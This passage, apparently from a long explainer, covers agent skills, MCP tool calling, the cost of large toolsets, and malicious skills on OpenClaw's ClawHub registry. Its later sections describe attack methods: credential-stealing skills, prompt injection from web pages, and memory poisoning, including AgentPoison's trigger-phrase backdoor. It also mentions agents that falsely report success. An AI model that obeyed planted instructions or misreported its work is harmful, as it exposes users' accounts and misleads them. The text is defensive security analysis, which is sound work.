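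Wu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills*, studied such changes on GitHub. They started from 67,264 public copies of six popular skill collections. They removed inactive copies, updates from the original and changes unrelated to existing skills, which left 1,126 cases in which somebody had adapted a skill. Claude Opus 4.8 proposed categories and labelled the cases. Two of the researchers reviewed the categories, checked 318 of the labelled records and mostly agreed with the model (Cohen's κ = 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

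The resulting list has 46 patterns of change in 13 families. Developers rewrote what the skill does, reworded it so that agents would find it, tightened its rules, and translated it for other tools and languages. Wu and colleagues call this a reuse paradox, because people publish skills to save others work, but those who reuse them then spend a lot of effort refitting them. Changes to one part often required changes to another, as in the MySQL example. In 18.6% of cases, the developer added security-sensitive content. This content doesn't make the skills malicious, but it is written in ordinary prose, so tools that scan code for security problems won't detect it.

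The study shows how people adapt skills but not how often they need to, because it leaves out anyone who used a skill unchanged or edited a private copy.

A skill may also need adapting for a different model. In *Skill is Not One-Size-Fits-All*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) wrote the same advice at three levels of detail and gave it to four sizes of Qwen3 on ALFWorld. The 4B model did best with the middle version, and the 14B and 32B models with the most detailed one. The 8B model did best with no skills. Without them it often found a short, direct series of actions, while the skills led it to explore and deliberate too much.

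Their method, MASA, rewrites the skills for each model while leaving that model's weights alone. A stronger model receives records of failed attempts and a profile of the target model's strengths and weaknesses, then proposes new wording. MASA tries it out and scores each attempt as:

R = success − λ · (share of steps that change nothing)

Success is 1 or 0, and λ sets the penalty for getting stuck. For general advice, MASA keeps a new version only if it scores higher than the current best. For advice on one type of task, it explores several lines of revision in parallel, because different strategies may work. The table gives success rates on ALFWorld.

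| Model | No skills | Shared skills | Skills rewritten by MASA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 17.1% | 20.0% | 31.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 32.1% | 25.0% | 57.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 37.9% | 42.1% | 64.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 36.4% | 41.4% | 65.7% |

Some of this improvement probably comes from correcting mistakes in the advice itself, which hundreds or thousands of trial runs would reveal, rather than from matching the skill to the model. The test with three levels of detail is better evidence that models need different wording, because the advice stayed the same. The search takes too many trial runs to repeat for every new skill, so Yu and colleagues also trained a small separate model to rewrite skills in one step.

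All four Qwen3 models are small and old by the standards of late 2026. Stronger models seem less likely to be harmed by a skill that doesn't suit them, since every combination in SkillsBench gained on average. They still benefit unequally. In OpenHands, with identical skills, Claude Opus 4.8 gained 8.4 points and GLM 5.1 gained 25.7, so Opus went from 13 points ahead of GLM without skills to 4 points behind with them.

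## Added tools: the Model Context Protocol and the cost of a growing toolset

Tools give an agent new actions or data, while skills provide instructions for using what it already has. A skill can describe how to book a meeting room, but the agent needs a tool that connects it to the calendar to make the booking. If a skill includes a script, the agent runs it with its shell tool, so the skill adds no access that the shell didn't already provide.

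### How a tool call works

For each tool, the harness puts a definition in the context. It consists of a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, which lists the arguments the tool accepts. A weather tool might have the name `get_weather` and require one argument, a location. If a user asks whether to take an umbrella in New York, the model can't run the tool itself. It writes a short structured request:

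`{"name": "get_weather", "arguments": {"location": "New York"}}`

The harness detects the request, runs the program behind the tool and adds the result to the context. It then calls the model again, and the model either answers the user or makes another tool call. A task with five tool calls in a row therefore takes six calls to the model.

A schema defines which arguments are valid but not how people normally fill them in. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* gives the example of a support-ticket tool that accepts any text as the due date, so the schema doesn't show whether to write "2024-11-06" or "Nov 6, 2024". Adding a few sample calls to the tool definitions raised accuracy from 72% to 90% in an internal test with complicated arguments.

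### Connecting a server

Developers once had to write a separate connection for every pair of agent and service, so ten agents and twenty services would need 200 connections. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 as a common format. Each service now needs one server (a program that offers its tools), and each agent needs one client inside its harness, so the same example takes 30 programs instead of 200.

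To connect the weather service, a developer adds the server's address to the agent's settings and logs in if the service requires it. The client sends a `tools/list` request, and the server returns its tool definitions, including the one for `get_weather`. When the model requests that tool, the client sends `tools/call` with the tool's name and the location. The server runs the query and returns text such as "72°F, partly cloudy", which the harness adds to the context.

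The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* specification (2026) defines two kinds of error. If a request names a tool that doesn't exist, the server returns a protocol error, which a model can rarely fix. If the tool runs but rejects an argument, such as a departure date in the past, the result includes an explanation of the problem so that the model can correct the date and try again.

The specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, but doesn't require it. It also allows a server's list of tools to change over time. A person decides to extend the agent by connecting a server, but the server's owner can later add or change tools without asking the user. The user therefore has to trust the owner as well as the tools the server first offered.

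### MCP in late 2026

The version of MCP released on 28 July 2026 made the protocol stateless, as language models are. Under the previous version, the client had to open a session and attach the session's identifier to every request, which tied the client to the copy of the server that had issued the identifier. The Model Context Protocol's (2026) preview of the release shows the same search request before and after the change. The new request includes the protocol version and the client's identity, so any copy of the server can handle it.

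A server that needs to keep data between calls can return an identifier for the model to use in later calls. For example, a shop's `create_basket` tool might return `bsk_a1b2c3`, which the model then includes whenever it adds an item. The server stores the basket, but the identifier is in the agent's context. If compaction drops it, or a new session begins, the agent can't find the basket again unless it also saved the identifier in a note.

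MCP's main software kits get almost half a billion downloads a month, according to the Model Context Protocol's (2026) release announcement. Download counts overstate use, because automated systems fetch the same package repeatedly. The monitoring company Honeycomb gives better evidence of use in the same announcement, reporting that agents make nearly 20% of its monthly interactive queries. Claude's directory lists more than 950 servers, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

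### What many tools cost

Tool definitions are much longer than skill descriptions. Anthropic counted about 55,000 tokens for 58 tools from five servers, or roughly 950 tokens per tool. Slack's 11 tools averaged about 1,900 tokens each. An agent with this setup has all 55,000 tokens in its context even when the user's question needs no tools. Anthropic has seen definitions take up 134,000 tokens in its own systems.

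Tool results also add to the tokens a model must process. Suppose a user asks an agent to download a meeting transcript from Google Drive and attach it to a customer's record in Salesforce. The downloaded transcript enters the context, and the model then has to write it out again as an argument to the Salesforce tool. Anthropic estimates that this could add 50,000 tokens for a two-hour meeting. The model may also make a mistake while copying.

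A long list of tools also makes it harder for an agent to choose the right one, especially when names are similar, such as `notification-send-user` and `notification-send-channel`. According to Anthropic's *Tool search tool*, Claude chooses less accurately once it has more than 30 to 50 tools.

### Searching for tools

One remedy is to leave most definitions out of the context until the agent needs them. The harness first loads a search tool, which takes about 500 tokens, and perhaps the three to five tools the agent uses most. To open a pull request on GitHub, the agent searches for "github", and the harness loads the few definitions that match. In Anthropic's example with more than 50 tools, this reduced the context in use from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700.

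Accuracy also improved in Anthropic's internal tests with large tool libraries, from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Opus 4.5. The newer model had less to gain because it was already more accurate with the full list. OpenAI found no gain in accuracy when it tested tool search with GPT-5.4 on 250 tasks with 36 MCP servers, but the agent used 47% fewer tokens in total.

As with skills, the agent may never find a tool with a vague description, such as Anthropic's example "Execute order query". Each search also takes an extra call to the model. After compaction removes the loaded definitions, the agent has to search for them again. Anthropic says loading all definitions at the start is usually faster when there are fewer than about ten tools.

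### Calling tools from code

The other remedy keeps tool results out of the context by having the model write a program that calls the tools. The harness runs the program in a sandbox (an isolated environment), and only what the program prints enters the context.

Anthropic illustrates this with a question about which members of a 20-person team went over their travel budget. With ordinary tool calls, the agent fetches each person's expenses separately, and more than 2,000 expense items enter the context for the model to add up. With code, Claude writes a short Python program that fetches everyone's expenses, compares each person's total with the budget and prints the names of the two or three who exceeded it. On complex research tasks, calling tools from code reduced average token use from 43,588 to 27,297. Accuracy on a test of finding internal information also rose, from 25.6% to 28.5%.

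The model can no longer notice anything odd in the data it doesn't see. Anthropic's sample program adds up every expense the tool returns and compares the total with the travel limit. If the tool also returned office supplies, the program would name the wrong people, and Claude, seeing only a list of names, would have little reason to suspect a mistake. Running code written by a model also requires a secure sandbox, monitoring and limits on computing resources, which ordinary tool calls don't need.

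Code can also reduce how much of the model's context tool definitions take up. In November 2025 Anthropic proposed presenting each tool as a file in a folder, so that the agent reads only the files it needs before writing its program. *Code Mode*, from the internet company Cloudflare, applies a similar idea to the company's entire programming interface. Its server offers two tools, `search` and `execute`. The model writes code to search the interface's documentation, receives the part that matches, and then writes code to carry out the operation. Cloudflare keeps the user's login credentials outside the generated code, which can make requests but can't read the credentials. Red Hat's *Code execution with MCP* (2026) reports a test of a server with a single tool, `run_python`.

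| Source | Method | What it compared | Fewer tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Tools as files, called from code | An example with 150,000 tokens before and 2,000 after | 98.7% |
| Cloudflare | Search and execute | Definitions for its whole interface, 1.17 million tokens before and about 1,000 after | 99.9% |
| Anthropic | Tool search | Context in use before work begins | 89% |
| Red Hat | One Python tool | Token overhead on identical tasks | 53% |
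| OpenAI | Tool search | All tokens over 250 tasks | 47% |
| Anthropic | Tools called from code | Average over research tasks | 37% |

The largest reported token savings cover only tool definitions or come from a chosen example. Cloudflare's baseline of 1.17 million tokens of definitions is also hypothetical, since it wouldn't fit in a million-token context window. Savings over whole tasks are smaller, between a third and a half, because the agent still has to read the request, reason and write its answer.

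### When new tools break old tasks

A developer who adds tools expects the agent to do more without losing anything it could already do. *EvoHarnessBench* (Ke, Patil and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this holds, using 802 tasks arranged into 17 streams of three to six stages. Each stage adds tools in nine of the streams, skills in four, and specialist agents to which a lead agent can delegate work in the other four. Everything added stays available in later stages. Most streams involve office software, such as calendars, email and customer service systems. The others come from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional tasks in many kinds of software.

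Each task enters the stream at the first stage where the agent has everything it needs to solve it. At every stage, a fresh agent with no notes from earlier stages attempts the new tasks and all the earlier ones. By the last stage of the tool streams, an average of 89% of the available tools are irrelevant to a given task.

Backward transfer measures what happens to the earlier tasks:

BWT = Σ_i n_i · (P_(T,i) − P_(i,i)) / Σ_i n_i

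Here n_i is the number of test tasks introduced at stage i, P_(i,i) is the agent's success rate on them at that stage, and P_(T,i) is its success rate on the same tasks at the final stage, T. The sum leaves out tasks introduced at the final stage, because nothing new arrives after them.

Suppose a stream has three stages, with task A introduced at the first and task B at the second. The agent tries each task ten times when it is new and ten times at the end. It solves A eight times at first and five times at the end, and B six times at first and seven times at the end. Backward transfer is ((0.5 − 0.8) + (0.7 − 0.6)) / 2 = −0.10, a loss of ten percentage points. Ke and colleagues report relative changes. Dividing −0.10 by the average starting rate of 0.7 gives a relative change of −14%.

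Each added definition changes the context c, which can change every choice the agent makes, so the agent can get worse at A even with the same weights. Small drops in accuracy add up over a long task. The benchmark's tool tasks need about seven tools on average. If an agent chose correctly 99% of the time at each of seven steps, it would get all seven right in 93% of attempts. At 95% per step, this would fall to 70%.

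### Tools, skills and specialist agents

The actual loss from adding tools was small. The largest average decline on earlier tasks was 5.3%, and AutoGen, a harness for teams of agents, did 2.3% better on earlier office tasks as tools were added. An overview in the same paper puts the loss at 12.1%, so its exact size is uncertain.

Extra tools could even help. Ke and colleagues compared agents given the full set of tools with agents given only those listed as necessary for each task. With the full set, GPT-5 solved 30.2% of the office tasks, up from 26.0% with only the necessary tools, but it used 2.8 times as many tokens. The extra tools probably offered other ways to find information or complete a step. Most of the office streams end with 28 to 66 tools, only slightly beyond the range where Anthropic reports that Claude begins to choose tools less accurately. The agents also received the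 whole list at once, so the results don't show whether tool search would prevent the loss.

Adding skills made almost no difference, possibly in part because GPT-5 opened almost none of the available skills, and an unopened skill adds only a short description to the context. The largest loss was 4.0%.

Specialist agents caused the largest loss, 34.7%, on the Agents' Last Exam tasks. In these streams the lead agent has no tools, so it has to choose the right specialists and combine their work. Ke and colleagues examined office tasks that the lead agent had solved before but later failed. These failures happened more often because the lead agent had stopped calling some of the specialists that contributed to the earlier success than because it had called irrelevant, newly added ones.

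The 34.7% drop may represent only one or two tasks, if it counts solved tasks. OpenAI's Codex, running on GPT-5, solved only about 4% of the 63 Agents' Last Exam tasks, or roughly three, with the full set of specialists. On the office tasks, the same agent did slightly better with the full set (8.8%) than with only the necessary specialists (6.5%), though the difference is within the margin of error.

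### Whether notes stay useful

Ke and colleagues also let agents learn from practice tasks at each stage and carry what they learned to the next. The table shows the share of separate test tasks in the tool streams that GPT-5 solved with different kinds of memory. ReasoningBank stores short lessons from past attempts, and MemToolAgent stores reflections on what the agent did and how it turned out.

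| Memory | Office tasks | Agents' Last Exam |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.2% | 12.2% |
| Full records of past attempts | 33.0% | 7.9% |
| ReasoningBank | 36.9% | 11.1% |
| MemToolAgent | 38.6% | 10.1% |

On the office tasks, the notes stayed useful as tools were added. To check whether adding tools gradually had lowered MemToolAgent's score, Ke and colleagues repeated the test with every tool available from the start. It scored 37.9%, no better than when the tools were added in stages, so the notes written with a smaller toolset apparently did not hurt its later performance. MemToolAgent did better than the agent without memory but used about twice as many tokens.

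None of the three kinds of memory helped on Agents' Last Exam. Each percentage is based on only 63 tasks, so the drop from 12.2% to 10.1% is little more than one task. The drop with full records is larger and harder to dismiss.

The benefit of notes depended heavily on their content. When Ke and colleagues added details of each tool's interface to ReasoningBank's lessons, its score on the office tasks fell from 36.9% to 30.3%, which wiped out the benefit of having notes. The agent already had those details in the current tool definitions, and the result suggests that repeating them drew its attention away from the lessons.

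Learning can also improve an agent's performance on old tasks while making it worse at new ones. Forward transfer measures how the agent's success on a stage's new tasks changes after it practises at that stage. GEPA, a method that rewrites the agent's standing instructions, improved performance on earlier tasks in the tool streams, but its forward transfer on Agents' Last Exam was −28.5%. Practice with the new tools made the agent worse at the new test tasks, perhaps because the instructions fitted the practice tasks too closely.

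Notes about tools can go wrong in more ways with real toolsets than in EvoHarnessBench, because real servers also remove tools and change how they work. In EvoHarnessBench, a tool recommended in an old note still works, though a better one may have been added since. In TEPA's test, the recommended tool had stopped working, and the agent did worse when it kept every old note than when it had none.

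## Skills from strangers: OpenClaw and its public registry

Installing a skill or connecting a tool means trusting whoever wrote it. With OpenClaw, a free personal agent that spread quickly in early 2026, that person is often a stranger. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025 under another name. By early March 2026, 247,000 people had starred its code on GitHub, which is similar to bookmarking it.

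OpenClaw runs continuously on the user's own computer and sends its requests to an outside model, such as Claude, GPT or DeepSeek. The user talks to it through a messaging app and can give it access to email, calendars and files. It keeps its memory in files such as MEMORY.md. It can also install skills from a public registry called ClawHub. These skills use the SKILL.md format described earlier.

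### Who controls what

The user chooses the model, connects the accounts and decides which skills to install. The agent decides when to open a skill and which commands to run. The skill's author controls the instructions and any scripts. *SoK* explains that these scripts run with all of the agent's permissions, even if the skill needs only a few. If the agent can read the user's passwords, a script in a recipe skill can read them too.

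A skill's author can also keep some control after a user has installed it. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a skill that offered advice on banks, brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges. Before each answer, it had the agent fetch a list of about 60 products from the author's website and recommend them through links that earned the author a commission. By editing that list, the author could change the agent's advice without publishing a new version that others could check.

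### From thousands of skills to tens of thousands

*Agent Skills* (Ling, Zhong and Huang, 2026) measured the early boom on skills.sh, a separate public marketplace. The marketplace grew from 2,179 skills on 16 January 2026 to 40,285 on 5 February. Almost a quarter of the new skills appeared on 25 January, as OpenClaw's popularity on GitHub was surging. The number of distinct skills was probably much smaller, because 46% of the listings shared a name with at least one other.

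ClawHub had 2,857 skills at the start of February. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) counted 33,399 by 20 March and 65,175 by 22 June. Growth then slowed, from about 350 skills a day over those three months to about 130 a day in the following three weeks. The most popular tenth of the skills made up 47% of all downloads.

### How many skills were harmful

Attackers arrived almost as soon as users did. Koi Security audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and reported on 1 February that 341 were malicious. VPNCentral's *OpenClaw adds VirusTotal scanning to block malicious ClawHub skills* gives these figures and adds that 335 of the malicious skills belonged to one campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc.

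*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) explains why the campaign was so easy to run. To publish a skill, an attacker needed only a SKILL.md file and an account more than a week old, and nobody verified the publisher's identity. The attackers gave their skills names resembling those of popular skills and inflated the download counts and ratings. The skills then stole saved passwords, login keys and cryptocurrency wallets. By 5 February, the Chinese security team Antiy CERT had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. The share of malicious skills in an audit therefore depends heavily on how many copies a few people uploaded.

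Two other audits used different methods. *ClawdPwned* checked 2,556 skills against a standard list of security risks for language model applications. In June 2026, OpenClaw published the results of scanning the whole registry with its own system, ClawScan, in which a model weighs the findings of three scanners.

| Audit | Skills examined | How it identified harmful skills | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
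| Koi Security, February 2026 | 2,857 (all of ClawHub) | Audit by a security company, which traced most of them to one campaign | 341 (11.9%) |
| *ClawdPwned* | 2,556 | Comparison with a list of known risks | 49 "likely malicious" (1.9%) |
| OpenClaw, June 2026 | 67,453 (all of ClawHub) | A model's verdict, based on three scanners | 206 (0.3%) |

Someone who picked ten skills at random at the start of February would have had about a 72% chance of getting at least one that was malicious. At June's rate, the chance would have been about 3%. By then, ClawHub had deleted or blocked many of the early skills, and tens of thousands of new ones had diluted those that remained. But the June figure includes only skills that ClawScan recognised as malicious, so the real share was probably higher.

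Some published figures are much higher because they measure something else. ClawScan labelled another 25,504 skills, or 38%, as suspicious. Ling and colleagues had a model rate the skills on skills.sh by the worst that could happen if someone misused them. It rated 30% as a moderate risk (for example, skills that could send email) and 9% as critical (for example, skills that could run any command). These ratings describe what a skill can do, so a useful skill for managing servers would rate as critical even if its author were honest. *SoK* gives a "malicious-skill rate" of 36.8% for ClawHub, which is so far above the audits in the table that it probably also counts skills that are merely risky or badly written.

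### What the registry changed

ClawHub began without automated scanning. In February 2026, OpenClaw announced that VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service owned by Google, would check every skill. VirusTotal compares a skill's files with known malware, and a language model then reads the whole package and summarises what it does. ClawHub approves a skill automatically if the verdict is benign, adds a warning if it is suspicious and blocks the download if it is malicious. It repeats the scan every day, in case a skill that looked clean turns out to be harmful. OpenClaw warned at the time that scanning would not catch every harmful skill, because a harmful instruction in ordinary language does not match any virus signature.

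Between February and May, Unit 42 still found five harmful skills that ClawHub had not blocked. Two stole data from Macs, and one of these had passed ClawHub's audit. A third was built to avoid scanning. The fourth was the skill that gave paid financial advice, and the fifth had agents pool their users' cryptocurrency in the author's wallet so the author could profit from the launch of a new token. ClawHub deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them.

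In June, ClawHub added SkillSpector, an NVIDIA scanner that looks for hidden instructions and for differences between what a skill claims to do and what it does. ClawHub also gave each skill a card listing its publisher, origin and scan results. ClawScan now reviews each new version of a skill before ClawHub lists it.

OpenClaw expected the scanners to agree on most skills, but all three flagged only 468 of the 67,453. Of the 206 skills that ClawScan classified as malicious, VirusTotal flagged 150 and SkillSpector only 14. That comparison favours VirusTotal, because ClawScan received VirusTotal's findings before classifying the skills.

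Xiong and Zhang ran a more independent test. Two people with software security experience examined 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results and judged that 69 needed a closer look. The results below are weighted to represent the 276 skills from which the 180 were sampled.

| Scanner | Share of the reviewers' concerns it caught | Share of its own flags the reviewers agreed with |
|---|---|---|
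| Language model | 61% | 67% |
| VirusTotal | 25% | 51% |
| Fixed rules for risky code | 22% | 75% |

The reviewers had concerns about 24% of the skills that no scanner flagged. Their concerns included privacy and financial risks as well as malware, so VirusTotal's low score partly reflects its narrower purpose. The 276 skills were those whose current files exactly matched an archive from March. This excludes newer and updated skills, so the figures may not hold for the whole registry.

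By late 2026, ClawHub had added another scanner, from the Chinese company Tencent. OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* describes how users can report a skill and moderators can hide it or ban its publisher. Malicious skills continued to appear. In November, *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported on findings by the security company Acronis. Other registries have the same problem. *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* (Zahn) describes a campaign that has used copies of popular skills since July. One copy was still available on skills.sh after passing three security scans.

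OpenClaw has published the scan results for all 67,453 skills, which makes some checks by outsiders easier. However, the public archive of the skills' files disappeared during Xiong and Zhang's study, and ClawHub stopped showing the text of users' comments, so other checks are now harder.

### Why a saved instruction is worse

A web page can contain instructions aimed at any agent that reads it, an attack called prompt injection. If the agent saves nothing, the attack can do damage only during that session.

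An attacker gains much more if the instruction reaches the memory store. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of obeying a harmful instruction in any one session. If the agent saves it in a file that loads every time, and each session is an independent chance, the probability that it obeys at least once in n sessions is:

1 − (1 − 0.05)ⁿ

After 30 sessions this is about 79%. The later sessions also happen while the user is doing something unrelated, perhaps with new accounts connected, so it is harder to trace the harm to a page the agent read weeks earlier.

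An installed skill can cause the same problem by writing to the agent's memory. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026) reports skills that change what an agent will do the next time it runs. ThreatDown's *Weaponizing autonomy* warns that instructions planted in MEMORY.md can remain after the user removes the skill, so someone has to inspect the memory files too. According to Unit 42, some early malicious skills on ClawHub also set up scheduled tasks on the computer that kept running after the skill was gone. *SoK* adds that an agent that writes its own skills could copy the harmful part of a malicious skill into each new one if it used that skill as a template.

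In *AgentPoison* (2024), Zhaorun Chen and colleagues tested memory poisoning on an agent that planned a car's movements, one that answered general questions and one that worked with medical records. They planted false examples that made up less than 0.1% of each agent's memory. When a request contained a particular trigger phrase, the agents retrieved a planted example about 80% of the time, and the harmful outcome followed in roughly 60% of cases. The agents performed almost as well as before on ordinary requests, so a user would have had little reason to suspect anything.

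The experiment assumed that the attacker could write to the agent's memory, could get the trigger phrase into a request and knew how the memory's search worked. A malicious OpenClaw skill would meet the first condition because it can edit the memory files. The attacker might not need the other two if the agent loads the poisoned file without a search. However, the experiment used models from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be better at refusing suspicious instructions.

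### What each defence leaves open

Limiting permissions reduces the damage a skill can do. A user can run the agent in a sandbox and connect only the accounts it needs, so that a malicious recipe skill has no passwords to steal. Version 2.0 of OpenClaw, released in August 2026, doesn't turn its sandbox on automatically. Even with a sandbox, a skill for sorting email must be able to read email. Limiting permissions also doesn't prevent bad advice. The skill with the paid recommendations, for example, needed little more than access to a website.

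A digital signature shows who published a skill and that nobody has altered it since, but the publisher may still be dishonest. The signature also doesn't cover anything the skill downloads later. Users may also misread the publisher's name. *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks* (Underhill, 2026) describes how publishers can claim names that seem to belong to somebody else. ClawHub has a process for settling disputes over names, but it depends on the rightful owner noticing the impostor.

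If an agent recorded where each memory came from, a user who removed a malicious skill could also delete the notes it had influenced. As with deleting a personal fact, this can fail when notes are summarized, because the summary may not keep track of their sources. Anthropic's session records narrow the search, though an agent may read dozens of pages in one session. Such records also help only after someone suspects a source. Until then, a poisoned note from a trusted colleague's document would look as reliable as any other.

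### Approving what one cannot judge

The remaining defence is to review a skill before installing it. A skill that a person chooses and installs is a human-directed extension, but their approval provides little oversight if they can't tell whether the skill is safe.

OpenClaw's *Security Audits* advises users to check a skill's findings, permissions, owner, downloads and stars, and to install only what they understand and trust. But Xiong and Zhang found that 78% of the skills listed in June had no stars and no comments, so most users could not rely on anyone else's opinion. Download counts can also mislead, since the ClawHavoc attackers inflated theirs.

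The permissions are hard to interpret too. Xiong and Zhang searched the text of the skills for signs of powerful abilities, such as running commands or using the network, and found at least one in 85% of those they could read. Rejecting all of these would rule out most skills, and a user can't tell a legitimate skill from a harmful one by its permissions alone.

Users can often read a whole skill themselves, since a typical one is only about two pages long, although the longest on skills.sh has 116,000 tokens. But they also have to understand any scripts and recognise when a routine-looking setup step will install malware. One of OpenClaw's maintainers warned that the program was too dangerous for anyone who didn't know how to use a command line. Some users install a skill that audits other skills, but they then have to trust the auditing skill.

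The security company AIR tested the whole chain of checks with a harmless fake skill. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the skill got past scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA and reached 26,000 agents by AIR's count. AIR has an interest in making such risks look serious, but even a much smaller number would mean that many people had accepted a skill without knowing its real purpose.

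Better warnings would help only if users could act on them. In June, more than a third of the registry carried ClawScan's "suspicious" label. Avoiding every skill with that label means giving up thousands of harmless ones, and users who get used to clicking past it are no safer than they were without it.

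## Skills the agent writes: from Voyager to Memento-Skills

An agent that writes its own skills avoids the risks of installing a stranger's, but someone still has to test whether the new skills work. In SkillsBench, agents did worse with skills they had written before attempting a task. Other systems write a skill after an attempt, when they have a record of what the agent did and whether it succeeded.

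### Voyager's library of programs

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that plays Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and make tools from them. The agent runs on GPT-4, whose weights never change, and stores what it learns as short programs.

Minecraft has no fixed goal, so Voyager first needs a task. GPT-4 proposes one based on what the agent is carrying, what is nearby and which tasks it has completed or failed. Its prompt includes instructions to vary the tasks and avoid any that are still too hard. In a desert, for example, a sensible proposal is to collect sand and cactus before looking for iron.

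GPT-4 then writes a program for the task, and the game runs it. For example, if the program tries to craft an acacia axe, which doesn't exist in Minecraft, GPT-4 receives the error message and changes the program to craft a wooden axe. In a separate call, GPT-4 judges from the agent's state whether the task is complete and, if not, suggests how to complete it. After four unsuccessful rounds, Voyager moves on to another task.

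Voyager saves each successful program in a library with a short description. For a new task, it searches the descriptions and shows GPT-4 the five closest programs, which GPT-4 can use as parts of a longer one.

Voyager found 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as earlier agents. It was the only agent tested that made a diamond tool, which it did in only one of three runs. Without its skill library, it made wooden and stone tools about as quickly but took 29 rounds instead of 21 to make an iron one, and it never made a diamond one.

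Wang and colleagues also put the agent in a new world with an empty inventory and had it try four unfamiliar tasks three times each. The table shows the average number of rounds in successful attempts.

| Task | With the library | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond pickaxe | 19 | 36 (one of three attempts failed) |
| Golden sword | 18 | 30 |
| Lava bucket | 21 | 27 |
| Compass | 18 | 26 |

Voyager completed 11 of the 12 attempts even without its library of stored programs, so the library mainly saved work. The library helped AutoGPT, another agent, more: AutoGPT completed none of its 12 attempts alone and four with Voyager's library.

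The library's quality depends on correctly judging which programs worked. When Wang and colleagues removed the separate GPT-4 check, the agent found 73% fewer items. The check also made mistakes, such as failing to count spider string as evidence that the agent had beaten a spider.

### From game programs to web routines

*Agent Workflow Memory*, by a different group (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024), applied the idea to websites. Its system, AWM, turns successful sequences of actions into general procedures, called workflows, and adds them to the agent's context. For example, after an agent orders dry cat food from Amazon, a model picks out a part of the task likely to recur, such as searching for a product, and replaces "dry cat food" with the placeholder `{product-name}`.

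When AWM has no worked examples, it learns from the agent's own attempts. After each task, a model judges whether the agent succeeded, and AWM extracts workflows only from attempts that the model accepts. Later workflows can extend earlier ones. On a map site, for example, the agent first learned to find a place by name, then used those steps to look up the place's zip code.

Wang and colleagues tested AWM with GPT-4 on WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on five websites, including a shop, a forum and a site for managing software projects. AWM completed 35.5% of the tasks. The best earlier agent without human-written guidance completed 23.5%, but only 15.0% when it received the pages in the same form as AWM. An agent with 14 workflows written by experts completed 33.0%.

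Many WebArena tasks share a template and differ only in their details, which might make memory look more useful than it is. When tested on only one task from each template, AWM still completed 33.2% of tasks, compared with 20.5% for the earlier agent.

Using a model to generalise the procedures mattered less than one might expect. A version that instead followed fixed rules, removing duplicate sequences and invalid steps but keeping the original details, completed 35.6% of the tasks. It averaged 6.3 steps per task, compared with 5.9 for the version that used a model.

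Wang and colleagues describe two ways workflows go wrong. The judging model sometimes accepts a failed attempt, which then becomes a faulty workflow. A correct workflow can also be too rigid if the agent runs it as a single action, as one variant allowed. When the agent entered "New York" on a flight-booking site, a list of nearby airports appeared, but the workflow had no step for choosing one. An agent that only reads the workflow can react to the list because it still chooses each action itself.

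### How Memento-Skills rewrites its library

AWM adds workflows after successes. *Memento-Skills*, from March 2026, describes a system that also revises its skills after failures. It starts with five basic skills, such as searching the web and using a terminal. A small search model, trained beforehand, picks a skill for each task, and the system can write a new one if none fits. The main model, Gemini 3.1 Flash, then carries out the task with the skill in its context.

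Next, a judging model compares the result with the correct answer. The system updates the skill's success rate:

U = successes / (successes + failures)

If the answer is right, the system moves on. If it is wrong, the system saves a general tip about the mistake, and a model reads the record of the attempt to decide which skill was most responsible. If that skill has been tried enough times and its success rate is below a set threshold, the system restructures it or writes a new skill. Otherwise, it edits the existing one.

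Suppose the agent gives the wrong opening year for a museum because it relied on a line in the search results. The system might trace the error to the web search skill and add an instruction to open the museum's own page before answering. To check the edit, a model writes a test case, the agent tries it with the revised skill, and the judge scores the result. If the result fails, the system restores the earlier version of the skill. The agent then tries the original question again, up to three times in the experiments on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web browsing and other tools.

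The other benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), consists of expert-written academic questions. The system built its skill library on training questions, then answered separate test questions. The baseline also retrieved skills and collected feedback, but it couldn't rewrite its skills or write new ones to replace those that failed.

| Benchmark | Training questions | Test questions | Baseline | Memento-Skills | Skills at the end |
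|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 100 | 65 | 52.3% | 66.0% | 41 |
| HLE | 788 | 342 | 17.9% | 38.7% | 235 |

The HLE result is much stronger evidence than the GAIA one. The gain on GAIA comes from about nine questions, few enough that chance could explain it. During the GAIA test, the system also never used most of the skills it had improved on the training questions, because the questions had little in common. HLE groups its questions by subject, and the agent often reused a skill from one biology question on another.

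On the training questions, accuracy rose from 65.1% to 91.6% on GAIA and from 30.8% to 54.5% on HLE. Part of this rise probably came from repeated attempts at the same questions. The judge also had the correct answers, which a deployed agent rarely gets. *Memento-Skills* cites a proof that this kind of learning converges on the best way to choose among stored skills, but the proof doesn't guarantee that the skills are correct.

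### Skills compiled from verified records

*Learning by Doing* (Chalef, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes Zep Agent Skills, a commercial service designed for companies, where an agent may wrongly report that it succeeded and its records may contain customers' personal details. The researchers work for Zep, which sells the service, and ran the experiments themselves.

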